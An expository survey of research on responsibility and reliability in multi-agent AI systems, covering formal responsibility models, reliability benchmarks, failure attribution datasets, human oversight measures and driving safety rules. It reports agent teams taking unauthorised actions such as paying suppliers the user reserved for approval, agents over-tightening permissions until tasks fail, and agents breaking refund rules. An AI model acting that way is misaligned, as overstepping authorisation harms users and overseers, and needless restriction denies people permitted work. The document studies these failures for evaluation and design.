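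One response is to allow excuses. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) discusses a robot that has to keep a plant alive on a day when it may rain. If the robot does not water the plant and no rain falls, it is passively responsible for the plant's death. Its responsibility is "inexcusable" if another available strategy would have saved the plant and was at least as good whatever the weather.

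In the lift example, suppose robot A takes the east lift and finds it broken. A could have succeeded by taking the west lift, so it is passively responsible for the failed delivery. But the west lift might equally have been the broken one, so A has an excuse. If A could have waited for a status message and then taken the working lift, it has no excuse, because waiting would have succeeded in both cases. A strategy is "best-effort" if no other strategy is at least as good in every case and better in some. De Giacomo and colleagues show that an agent avoids inexcusable responsibility by following a best-effort strategy, and that such a strategy always exists.

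Most robots have several goals and may not be able to achieve them all. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, give the example of Anna, a cleaning robot in a shopping centre. Suppose Anna could have watered the plants or emptied the bins, but not both, and did neither. She could have prevented either failure, but holding her responsible for both would treat her the same as a robot that had time for both jobs. Parker and colleagues therefore hold an agent responsible for a set of failures only if a single alternative strategy would have avoided all of them.

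They prove that the strategies that minimise both ordinary and inexcusable responsibility are exactly those that are non-dominated and minimise regret. A non-dominated strategy is much like a best-effort one. Regret, which decision theorists have long studied, is the gap between what an agent achieved and what it could have achieved, given what the others did.

The proof therefore shows that designers can get the same behaviour from older decision rules that don't mention responsibility. This weakens the case that autonomous agents need a special ability to reason about responsibility. The vocabulary of responsibility may still help people decide which failures to include and explain afterwards why a robot had an excuse, but neither paper tests this.

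### Agents that are too cautious

In Parker and colleagues' junction example, a car can avoid responsibility for a collision by never moving, but if both cars do this, neither crosses. This is similar to the robot that leaves the medicines in the pharmacy.

Cranefield and Oren warn that systems with "hardwired" accountability may inherit human caution through their designers' biases. The waiting cars would wait even without such a bias, because their only goal is to avoid collisions.

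If the designer adds crossing as a second goal, a car that waits forever is actively responsible for never crossing. But if avoiding a collision ranks strictly above crossing, a car that compares worst cases will still wait, since any move might cause a collision. To get the cars moving, the designer has to accept some risk of a collision or restrict what the other car may do. The probabilistic model allows the designer to accept some risk, since a low enough λ lets a car drive on when the risk is small. Parker and colleagues' 2023 model allows neither option, because it treats every plan that another agent could follow as possible, however unlikely. They suggest adding probabilities and beliefs about other agents in future work.

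### What the calculations require

Shapley shares take much longer to compute as the number of agents grows. The algorithm in the probabilistic model goes through every subset of the other agents and solves two optimisation problems for each. With 3 agents there are 4 subsets, with 20 there are about 500,000, and with 40 there are about 550 billion. The proof about memory does not guarantee a short running time, because a program can use little memory and still run for centuries. Designers can reduce the computation if many agents are interchangeable, or they can estimate the shares from a random sample of joining orders.

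Other tasks are difficult even for a single agent. Checking whether a plan anticipates passive responsibility is NP-complete. In Yazdanpanah and colleagues' 2019 model, checking whether a given group is responsible means answering a series of questions that can each be this hard. In the worst case, finding a best-effort strategy takes time that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the specification. This is 65,536 for n = 4 and more than 4 billion for n = 5. Finding a strategy that guarantees success is just as hard, so allowing for excuses adds little difficulty. Parker and colleagues outline how existing planning software could do their calculations, but leave a full implementation to future work.

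These models need information that faster computers would not supply. The 2023 planning model assumes that every agent knows what all the others can do. To work out responsibility after the event, the 2024 model also needs every agent's complete strategy, including what each would have done in situations that never arose. Parker and colleagues call this "a very strong demand", particularly when some agents are people.

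Rival robot firms might publish a list of their robots' abilities, but not the strategies that give them an advantage. Even an accurate list soon goes out of date. If the hospital works out which groups of robots are capable in the morning and a trolley blocks C's corridor at noon, the hospital's records will still show a spare robot in the afternoon.

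## Controlled tests of how reliably AI agents act, alone and in teams

Formal models of responsibility start from a list of what each agent can do. This list is hard to write for an agent built on a language model, because it may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers measure this inconsistency with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers.

### The same task, five times

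A benchmark score usually gives the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models to find out what this average leaves out. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

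Each model attempted tasks from two benchmarks. The 165 tasks from GAIA require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to simulated customers, and can change their bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. If it succeeds on a task in a fraction p of its runs, its outcome consistency for that task is

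(2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs on a task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. It scores 0.04 if it succeeds in three of five runs, and 1 if it succeeds in all five or fails all five. The overall score is the average across tasks.

An agent that always fails therefore counts as perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this because they want to measure reliability separately from capability. Their scores don't give the probability that an agent will succeed at a job, so a buyer also needs to know its success rate.

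Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose one agent always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100, and another has an 80% chance of completing each task. The first scores 1 for consistency, and its users can learn which tasks not to give it. The second would succeed five times in a row on only about 33 tasks. Its consistency score should be 0.36, but with only five runs per task, chance raises the expected score to about 0.49. Even an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2, so a low score may still overstate an agent's consistency.

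Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. The computation they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

### Robustness, predictability and safety

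Consistency is one of four dimensions that Rabanser and colleagues took from engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Another is robustness, or how well an agent copes when conditions change. To measure it, the researchers divide the agent's success rate under altered conditions by its normal success rate and cap the result at 1, so an agent that drops from 70% to 63% scores 0.9.

Researchers altered the test conditions in three ways. They made tools fail with probability 0.2, for example by timing out. They changed the tools' formats, such as the names of data fields. They also had a language model reword each instruction in five ways. Most models scored close to the maximum on the faults and format changes, but their scores on the rewordings differed widely. An agent might thus recover from a broken tool but still fail because a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel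 my subscription". The latest models were only modestly better at handling rewordings.

Predictability is how well an agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the agent rated how confident it was. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. An agent that states 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check. A system that hands doubtful cases to a human therefore depends on discrimination, which is the agent's ability to be more confident about its successes than its failures. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

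For safety, a language model read the record of each task, looked for broken rules and rated their severity from 0.25 to 1. The score is

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations).

Recent leading models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the other dimensions because an average can hide rare disasters. Their safety score can hide them too, since it gives 0.99 both to an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks and to one that commits a severe violation in 1%.

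The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although the models became much more accurate. Gains were moderate on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The overall rise may have been small partly because most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures.

Rabanser and colleagues list other limitations. They used only two benchmarks, and connected the models to each benchmark's tools with a single program. They relied on a language model to judge safety, and another team might reasonably have chosen different metrics. Where they could, they set the models' randomness to its minimum, which may make the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The sample of 26 airline tasks is also small, so a single task changes the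 success rate by almost 4 percentage points.

They conclude that the required reliability should depend on an agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant if someone checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

### How teams fail

Adding a second agent to check the first may help, but teams have failures of their own. Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified such failures from records of agents at work in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that human experts in the study identified 14 types of failure in five open-source systems on 150 tasks. The study seems to have grown later, since *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes more than 200 records from seven systems, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes more than 1,600 records.

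The 14 types fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* gives their shares as 41.77% for problems with the specification, 36.94% for misalignment between agents and 21.30% for problems with checking the work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same classification, lists examples of each, such as an agent repeating a step it has already finished, ignoring what another agent told it, or approving a wrong result.

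These percentages are shares of the failures found, so they do not show how often teams fail. They do suggest that fixing communication between agents would leave most failures in place. According to the review article, Cemri and colleagues tried clearer roles and better coordination, and found these insufficient. This suggests that working out who should do what is not enough to make a team reliable, although clearer roles may still be one of several necessary repairs. Cemri and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how teams are organised, and expect that better models alone will not remove every type of failure.

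### Authority and delegation

A team can also finish its work by doing something that nobody allowed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MasDrift* with 600 simulated office tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and law. In one task, the user asks the agents to check and prepare a batch of supplier payments, but reserves the right to approve them. The agents have tools both to prepare the batch and to pay the suppliers. There is no attacker, and every agent tries to do what the user asked.

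Xu and colleagues compared single agents, groups of peers, and hierarchies in which supervisors divide up the work and pass it down. The averages below cover five models. Those for hierarchies with two levels of supervisors, and the completion rate for single agents, were calculated from the published results for each model.

| Arrangement | Tasks with all required steps completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
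|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Eight peers | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Adding a third level of supervisors raised the completion rate by half a percentage point and the rate of unauthorised actions by eight points. The number of agents does not explain the difference, because the deepest hierarchy and the group of peers each had eight agents doing the tasks. Deeper hierarchies also involved more handovers and tool use, so Xu and colleagues do not attribute the increase to depth alone.

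More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handover, however deep the hierarchy was, when the first supervisor restated the task and weakened or omitted them. Extra levels mainly gave more agents the chance to act without the restriction. Xu and colleagues used a language model to trace these losses, so this explanation is less certain than the figures in the table, which are based on fixed rules for identifying unauthorised actions.

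The rate of unauthorised actions depended heavily on the model. With three levels of supervisors, teams built on Qwen3.7 Plus took unauthorised actions in 33.5% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for teams built on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol lost the restriction more often than any other model, but its agents rarely took unauthorised actions as a result. When Xu and colleagues gave a Sol supervisor cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers, the rate rose to an average of 24.9% across the four kinds of hierarchy, compared with about 9% for teams made up entirely of Nano. A firm that tested each model separately would not have predicted that the mixed team would do worse than either.

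The researchers also tested two remedies. In one, a separate program drew up rules from the user's original request and checked every action against them. This reduced unauthorised actions for all models and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. In the other, each agent passed a set of permissions to the next and could tighten but not loosen them. This stopped the unauthorised actions, but agents tightened the permissions so much that task completion fell by up to 36.3 percentage points.

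The results support the advice from Pan and colleagues to check consequential actions against the original authorisation. They also show the need to track who allowed what when work changes hands. But in the better remedy, a program outside the team did the tracking, which favours the weaker claim that designers should reason about responsibility over the stronger claim that the agents should.

### Agents that fail together

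A second agent is a good check on the first only if it tends to succeed where the first fails. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured this in 18,000 simulated retail and finance tasks, in which agent A passed its work to agent B. Each agent had to satisfy its own set of rules, and ordinary program code scored the results. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance.

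Agent A always ran a small model from Mistral. Agent B ran the same model, an even smaller Mistral model, or a Google model, with 6,000 tasks for each.

| Agent B's model | A fails | B fails | Both would fail if independent | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Different, same firm | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Different, other firm | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

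When both agents ran the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one of them failed. Agent B satisfied its rules in only 8% of the tasks that A failed. When B ran Google's model instead, this rose to 13%. Using a different model helped, but the agents' failures were still far from independent. Pairing models from different firms had no consistent advantage over pairing different models from the same firm.

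Two models can fail together without sharing a weakness, because the task may be too hard for either or, in a handover, A's mistake may cause B's. Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran smaller tests in which the agents worked separately, and agents on the same model still failed together more often than agents on different models. The difference between same-model and different-model agents is therefore better evidence of shared weaknesses than the 90% figure.

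Another of their tests suggests that inherited mistakes matter a great deal. When both agents ran the small Mistral model, B failed on 37.2% of tasks. They then gave A's job to a stronger model, Grok 4.5, and left B unchanged. A now failed on 1.7% of tasks, and B's failure rate fell to 5.9%, probably because it was receiving better work. Someone who looked only at B's record in the main test would have blamed it for many failures that began with A, which is why identifying the agent at fault is a separate research problem.

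Tests of agent teams need to record joint failures, as the hospital does. Suppose a team succeeds on a task only if all four of its agents do, and each agent succeeds on 75% of tasks. If each fails on a different quarter of the tasks, the team never succeeds, so the individual success rates don't guarantee any success for the team. If the failures are independent, the team succeeds on about 32% of tasks.

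Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four agents with the same model on 717 tasks, and all four succeeded on 53.3% of them. Using only the records of single agents and pairs, the researchers could guarantee with 95% confidence that all four would succeed on at least about 25% of tasks. Adding the records of how often each trio succeeded raised this guarantee to 41%. Their method does not assume that the agents succeed or fail independently.

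The study is a preprint by independent researchers. The models in its main test are small and fail on more than a third of the tasks, so its percentages may not apply to the stronger agents that firms would use.

### Information lost in reports

A reliable team member may also leave out information a colleague needs. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, describe a service centre that has 12 appointments and enough staff for 11, so an outside provider could take the last one. A specialist agent may report whether one particular provider is available, or whether any provider is. The reports are equally short and accurate. The planner may be able to finish at once with the first, but from the second it learns only whether a search is worthwhile, not whom to book.

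Ao and colleagues divide a planner's probability of error into two parts:

error = V + e,

where V is the lowest error anyone could achieve with the information in the reports, and e is the extra error from using that information badly. A reviewer who rereads the same reports can reduce only e. To reduce V, somebody has to go back to the original records.

In a test on eight service problems, a planner working only from reports made the correct decision in five. A second agent that reviewed the plan using the same reports also got five right. A reviewer that could open the original records got all eight right, and read 2.25 more records on average. Further thought could not have helped the planner, because it had already made the best possible use of its reports, and that still left an average error of 0.454.

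Eight problems are too few to estimate how much such reviews help in general, and Ao and colleagues deliberately kept the reports short. The result is more useful as an illustration of the mathematics. It also gives designers a reason to ask whether any checking agent can see something that the first agent could not.

Pan and colleagues cite a more general result from Ao and colleagues. Unless new information comes in, a team that delegates can do no better than an ideal decision maker who has all the team's information, because the ideal decision maker could work out every report the team would have sent and make the same decision. Real agents are not ideal, though, and in Xu and colleagues' tests, supervised teams completed more tasks than single agents with the same tools. Dividing the work can thus make up for an agent's limited ability to use the information it has, even if each handover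 loses some of it.

### From test results to failures in use

None of these percentages measures how often agents fail at work. Every task in Xu and colleagues' benchmark contains actions the user has reserved. If only 1 in 20 real tasks did, and nothing else changed, a rate of 19.8% in the benchmark would become about 1% in use. Nobody knows the real proportion of such tasks. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues set the probability of tool failure at 0.2, and a firm's own tools may fail far less often. Accelerated tests of driverless cars have the same limitation.

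Pan and colleagues say that estimating failure rates in use would require records of handovers, information sources, independent checks, connections between agents, outcomes and amount of use. Benchmarks can still help compare designs. If hierarchies overstep more often than peers on the same 600 tasks, a designer has reason to suspect that they will elsewhere too, even without knowing how often.

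The comparisons are less informative about agents with different owners. In the team experiments, all the agents work on the same user's task, and none has an employer who would benefit if it refused, as the hospital's robots could. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues also studied agents that share a coordinator and a workspace. The paper classifies failures among agents that serve different people or firms and keep their own information private. Some types have no equivalent in Cemri and colleagues' list, such as when one agent can do a task but the others never discover this. Other types on that list, such as losing a shared conversation history, cannot occur because these agents have no shared history.

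Repeated tests also leave out how people adapt to an agent. Rabanser and colleagues use the same tasks in all five runs, so that any change in the result comes from the agent. Real customers may learn that an airline's agent gives a refund to anyone who asks three times, just as the nurses learned that robot A would stop for them. An agent could then score well on every measure of consistency but become less reliable because its behaviour is easy to predict.

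## Experiments on tracing failures to an agent or a person

When a team of agents fails, the failure can't be repaired until someone finds where it began. In the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, many of agent B's failures began with agent A, which could not be seen from B's own record. Researchers have tested whether software can identify the agent at fault from a log, how much a human supervisor contributes to the result, and whom people blame when a person and a machine both make mistakes.

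### Finding the decisive step

Who&When, a dataset from 2025, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, annotators marked the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the run succeed. The agent that made this mistake counts as responsible for the failure. According to *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), several annotators read the logs independently and then settled their differences by discussion.

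This definition is a form of the "but for" test, so a log may have no decisive error if two agents each made a mistake that was enough on its own to make the answer wrong.

The Who&When experiments compared three ways of using a language model to find the error. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads from the beginning and stops at the step it identifies as the error. In binary search, it chooses which half of the log contains the error and repeats this on the chosen half, so a 64-step log takes six choices. The best scores were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

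Ma and colleagues improved the instructions by numbering the steps in each log and adding a short reminder of the annotators' guidance. On logs from hand-built systems, this raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 6% to 24%.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores. Their program first works out which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then lists suspicious steps, follows their effects through the log, and asks a language model which one, if corrected, would have made the task succeed.

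In one log, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12. At step 16, another agent used the table to compare two top-ten lists but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, so it counted five shared films instead of six. The system gave the wrong count at step 19. The program traced the failure to step 16, as the annotators had.

Deng and colleagues also reran the older methods on the same 184 logs. These are the results with one of their three language models, GLM-5.2:

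| Method | Correct agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

Every method in this table used the same model and the same logs, so their scores can be compared directly. Comparisons with the 2025 scores are less reliable. With a newer model, the best of the older methods found 31.5% of the steps, so better models probably account for much of the improvement since 2025. Test conditions also differ between studies. For example, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answer to each task, while *BLADE* (2026) withholds the answers. With only 184 logs, chance could also move a score of 52.7% by about 7 points either way.

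The new program is mostly better at finding the exact step where the error occurred. The all-at-once method came within three steps of the marked error almost as often, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it did so slightly more often. An engineer who reads the neighbouring steps anyway will gain less from the new program than the exact-step scores suggest.

On Who&When, *AgenTracer* reports a gain of up to 18.18% over large commercial models, and *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one of up to 24.27% over earlier methods. The baselines differ, so these gains cannot be used to rank the methods.

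### Planted errors

Annotating logs by hand is slow, so researchers building later datasets often plant the errors themselves. For *Who&When Pro*, researchers exactly replayed the start of successful runs and then made an agent go wrong, producing 12,326 failed runs. Because they planted each error and, according to *ReCast* (2026), kept it only if it turned success into failure, they know where each failure began.

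Deng and colleagues' program found the exact step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs from this dataset. With the same model, the all-at-once method found 69.7% of the steps in this sample but only 17.9% in Who&When. The planted errors must therefore be much easier to find, so the program's high score does not mean that tracing has become reliable.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words alone, without seeing the task or the other steps. It picked out the planted error in all 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, whereas GPT-4.1, which read the whole runs, found it in 58.8%. In all but one of these runs, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the error, because of how the dataset's creators had planted it.

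A model can learn to rely on this accidental clue instead of learning to find mistakes. Xu and Gao trained models on some of these runs, and the models scored at least 99.7% on the others. When the researchers added reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points. Deng and colleagues also use general-purpose models, so their program is less likely to depend on this clue.

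Which method looks best can depend on the mix of planted and natural errors in the test. On AFTraj, a dataset with 108 planted and 55 natural failures, GPT-4.1 and a word-based classifier each found 82 of the 163 errors. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A firm tracing its own failures would probably do better with GPT-4.1, because those failures occur naturally.

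Some scoring rules reward blaming every agent. In Aegis, another dataset, the task is to identify the set of faulty agents. Xu and Gao show that naming every agent scores 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But naming every agent identifies the exact set in only 1.5% of cases, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

Tracing may be easier in a system whose agents and tasks stay the same, because its failures recur. In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined failures in three such systems and sorted each system's failures into just three types. Their program diagnoses new failures by comparing them with past ones. It scored between 63% and 79%, but on a different measure from the one used for Who&When. This approach might suit the hospital's robots until one of the firms updates its software.

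### Why experts disagree

Ma and colleagues rechecked 29 logs from Who&When and considered the marked answer uncertain in 14. GPT-5 chose the marked step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. Some of its apparent mistakes may therefore have been reasonable answers.

In nine of the 14 uncertain logs, the agents had tried several plans, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the marked step. In five, the agents had coordinated badly. Some logs had more than one of these problems. In one case of bad coordination, a supervising agent told a web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. The browsing agent's share of the failure depends partly on whether it had a duty to report impossible instructions, which the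 log may not show.

Experts may also disagree about what the agents should have done. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), In, Kim and colleagues had three experts read 289 logs and mark every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. For instance, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. The researchers conclude that a failure often has several plausible attributions, and recommend ranking steps by how many experts marked them. Since the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, they may have agreed about the main error more often than these figures suggest.

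Annotators agreed much more closely in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), where three people looked for the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.91 for customer-service tasks and 0.67 for programming tasks. The programming runs were about four times as long, which probably made them harder to judge. Customer-service agents also work under written rules, such as refund policies, so annotators have less room to disagree about what an agent should have done. If these rules explain part of the difference, assigning duties in advance makes failures easier to trace, but the study did not test this.

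Incomplete logs add to the uncertainty. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites a study in which attribution improved by up to 76.5% when the logs included each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. Failures involving agents with different owners may therefore be hard to trace, since rival firms are reluctant to share their robots' inputs.

### Rerunning a corrected step

A log can provide evidence that a correction would have worked, but not proof, so Ma and colleagues test each correction. They return the system to the suspected step, change an instruction or a plan, and let the agents continue from there. They run each test three times because the agents' behavior varies from run to run.

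They consider their suspicion validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and refuted if the agents mostly follow the correction but still make little progress. In one refuted case, they had told an agent to open a file it had already opened.

The researchers tested 99 corrections on GAIA tasks from Who&When. They validated 16.2%, partly validated 5.1% and refuted 21.2%. The other 57.6% were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the correction. For example, the researchers told a web-browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of a page, but it could scroll only one screen at a time. After the researchers added a tool for this and improved PDF handling, the agents could solve three tasks whose results had been inconclusive.

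Ma and colleagues also found that several corrections could each make the same failed run succeed. A successful rerun therefore shows that the correction was enough to fix the problem, but not that the agent at that step was the only one at fault.

A rerun may also succeed by luck. If the agents succeed in 30% of reruns without a correction, at least two of three reruns will succeed about 22% of the time, and engineers would wrongly count the suspicion as validated. They can guard against this by rerunning the same step unchanged as well.

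Tracing failures can make agents more reliable. Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to a program that turns records of past runs into reusable advice for agents. The agents then scored 6 to 15 percentage points higher on test tasks than they did with the program's usual method. This supports part of Yazdanpanah and colleagues' argument, because finding where a failure began helped to prevent later ones. But no agent or person had to answer for the failure or face a penalty, so the improvement came from the diagnosis alone.

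Failures can also begin with a person. In *POIROT* (2026), researchers planted faults in a medical system made up of software agents, hardware and people. Any combination of its seven components may be at fault, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible answers. In one scenario, a child's parent presses the team to hold more treatment sessions than the protocol allows. Software that traces the failure to the parent may be right about the cause, but the team was presumably responsible for keeping to the protocol.

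### How much the human determines

A person who has the final say over a machine's action may still have little influence on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this influence with entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty. They define the human's responsibility as

responsibility = H(Z given Y) / H(Z),

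where Z is the action taken, Y is the machine's output, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action, and H(Z given Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. The result is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the action and 1 if it has no bearing on it.

Suppose a program recommends releasing half of a hospital's medicine orders and withholding the other half, and a pharmacist makes the final decision on each order. If she follows 90% of both kinds of recommendation, her responsibility is 0.47. If she follows 99%, it falls to 0.08, although her job description is the same.

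Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a human operator who decides whether to attack. They conclude that the human's share of responsibility is often low, even when designers give the human major functions. If the machine is much better at recognising targets, a rational operator will usually accept its classification. They therefore consider broad "human in the loop" policies misleading.

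A person's duty may exceed their influence because they lack the authority to act or cannot understand what the machine is doing. Even someone with full authority to override the machine may rarely change the outcome.

According to Douer and Meyer, the Chockler–Halpern formula, 1/(k + 1), is of limited use for this purpose because it applies to one known outcome. Designers need an average over many future outcomes. But estimating that average requires assuming that the people, the machine and their surroundings behave the same way over time. The nurses who learned to step in front of robot A would break this assumption.

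The model also treats an operator who must approve each attack the same as one who can only veto it, because both have the final say. In practice, the difference could be large. If the operator is distracted, an attack that needs approval will not happen, but one that can only be vetoed will go ahead.

The score measures how far a person's decisions depart from the machine's output, not how good the decisions are. A pharmacist who decided by tossing a coin would score 1. One who carefully checked every order would score 0 if she and the program were always right, even though she would stop a wrong order if the program recommended one. A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely at the supervision, but not proof that the supervisor is useless.

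Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two laboratory experiments. Participants sorted items into two categories with the help of programs that differed in ability. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both how much the participants actually contributed and how much they thought they had contributed.

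The exception was participants who were poor at the task but had a much better program to help them. They relied on it less than they should have, so they contributed more than the model predicted for an ideal user. Increasing a person's influence can therefore make a system less reliable. For example, if a program is right 95% of the time and a person is right 60% of the time, and the person ignores the program in a randomly chosen fifth of cases, the share of correct decisions falls from 95% to 88%.

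These experiments used simple tasks with two possible answers. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes applying the model to real-life responsibility as an initial step and calls for work on more complex automation.

### Whom people blame

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020), participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers, each a human or a machine, shared control of it. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. But if a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

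Awad and colleagues worry that the public will react too weakly to faults in automated cars. If juries judge crashes the same way, manufacturers may have less reason to fix those faults. The researchers therefore suggest that national laws may regulate the cars' safety better than court cases would. However, their participants read short descriptions that clearly stated the mistakes, whereas a jury would hear evidence and legal instructions.

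These findings need not conflict with those of Douer and Meyer, whose participants had a fairly accurate sense of their own influence, because the two groups answered different questions. Douer and Meyer's participants rated their own contribution to a routine task, while Awad and colleagues' participants judged other people and machines after a death. Someone can recognise that a driver had little influence and still think that the driver should have been paying attention.

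### What a named supervisor can prevent

Suppose the hospital's program recommends a wrong medicine order, the pharmacist approves it, and a patient is harmed. Under the definition used for Who&When, the program is responsible, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have prevented the harm. The definition will often favour supervisors, because they usually act after the agents they supervise. The hospital's rules, however, required the pharmacist to check the order. If the public judges the case as Awad and colleagues' participants judged the crashes, it will blame the program less than if the program alone had made a mistake.

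None of these judgments shows how often the pharmacist can stop a wrong order. If the program gets 10 orders in 1,000 wrong and she catches one, she prevents a tenth of the errors, although she has a duty to check every order. Her overall rate of agreement with the program would not show this, because most of its recommendations are correct.

The hospital could find out by mixing wrong recommendations into her work and counting how many she rejects, with a safeguard that keeps those medicines from reaching patients. She would have to catch about 300 planted errors without a miss to show with 95% confidence, by the 3/λ rule, that she misses fewer than 1 in 100. The result would apply only to similar errors and a similar workload, and she might check more carefully than usual if she knew about the test.

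## Engineering methods that build responsibility into a system

The pharmacist has a duty to check each order because the hospital wrote a rule before the program went into use. Engineers and lawmakers have tried to settle duties in advance for other autonomous systems. Their methods include equations for a car's braking, diagrams of who does which task, reports that software agents must send one another, and an Act of Parliament.

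### Driving rules that assign fault

A driverless car on a busy motorway cannot be guaranteed never to crash, because it cannot stop a car in the next lane from steering into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash and that compensates for reasonable mistakes by others. The researchers developed their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when doing something that could harm others.

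The simplest rule is to keep a safe distance from the car in front. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes only as hard as others can rely on it to brake. It still stops in time if the gap is at least

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least it then brakes, and B is the most the front car brakes. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is 0.

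Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Before it brakes, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

| Assumptions | Safe distance |
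|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 73.4 m |
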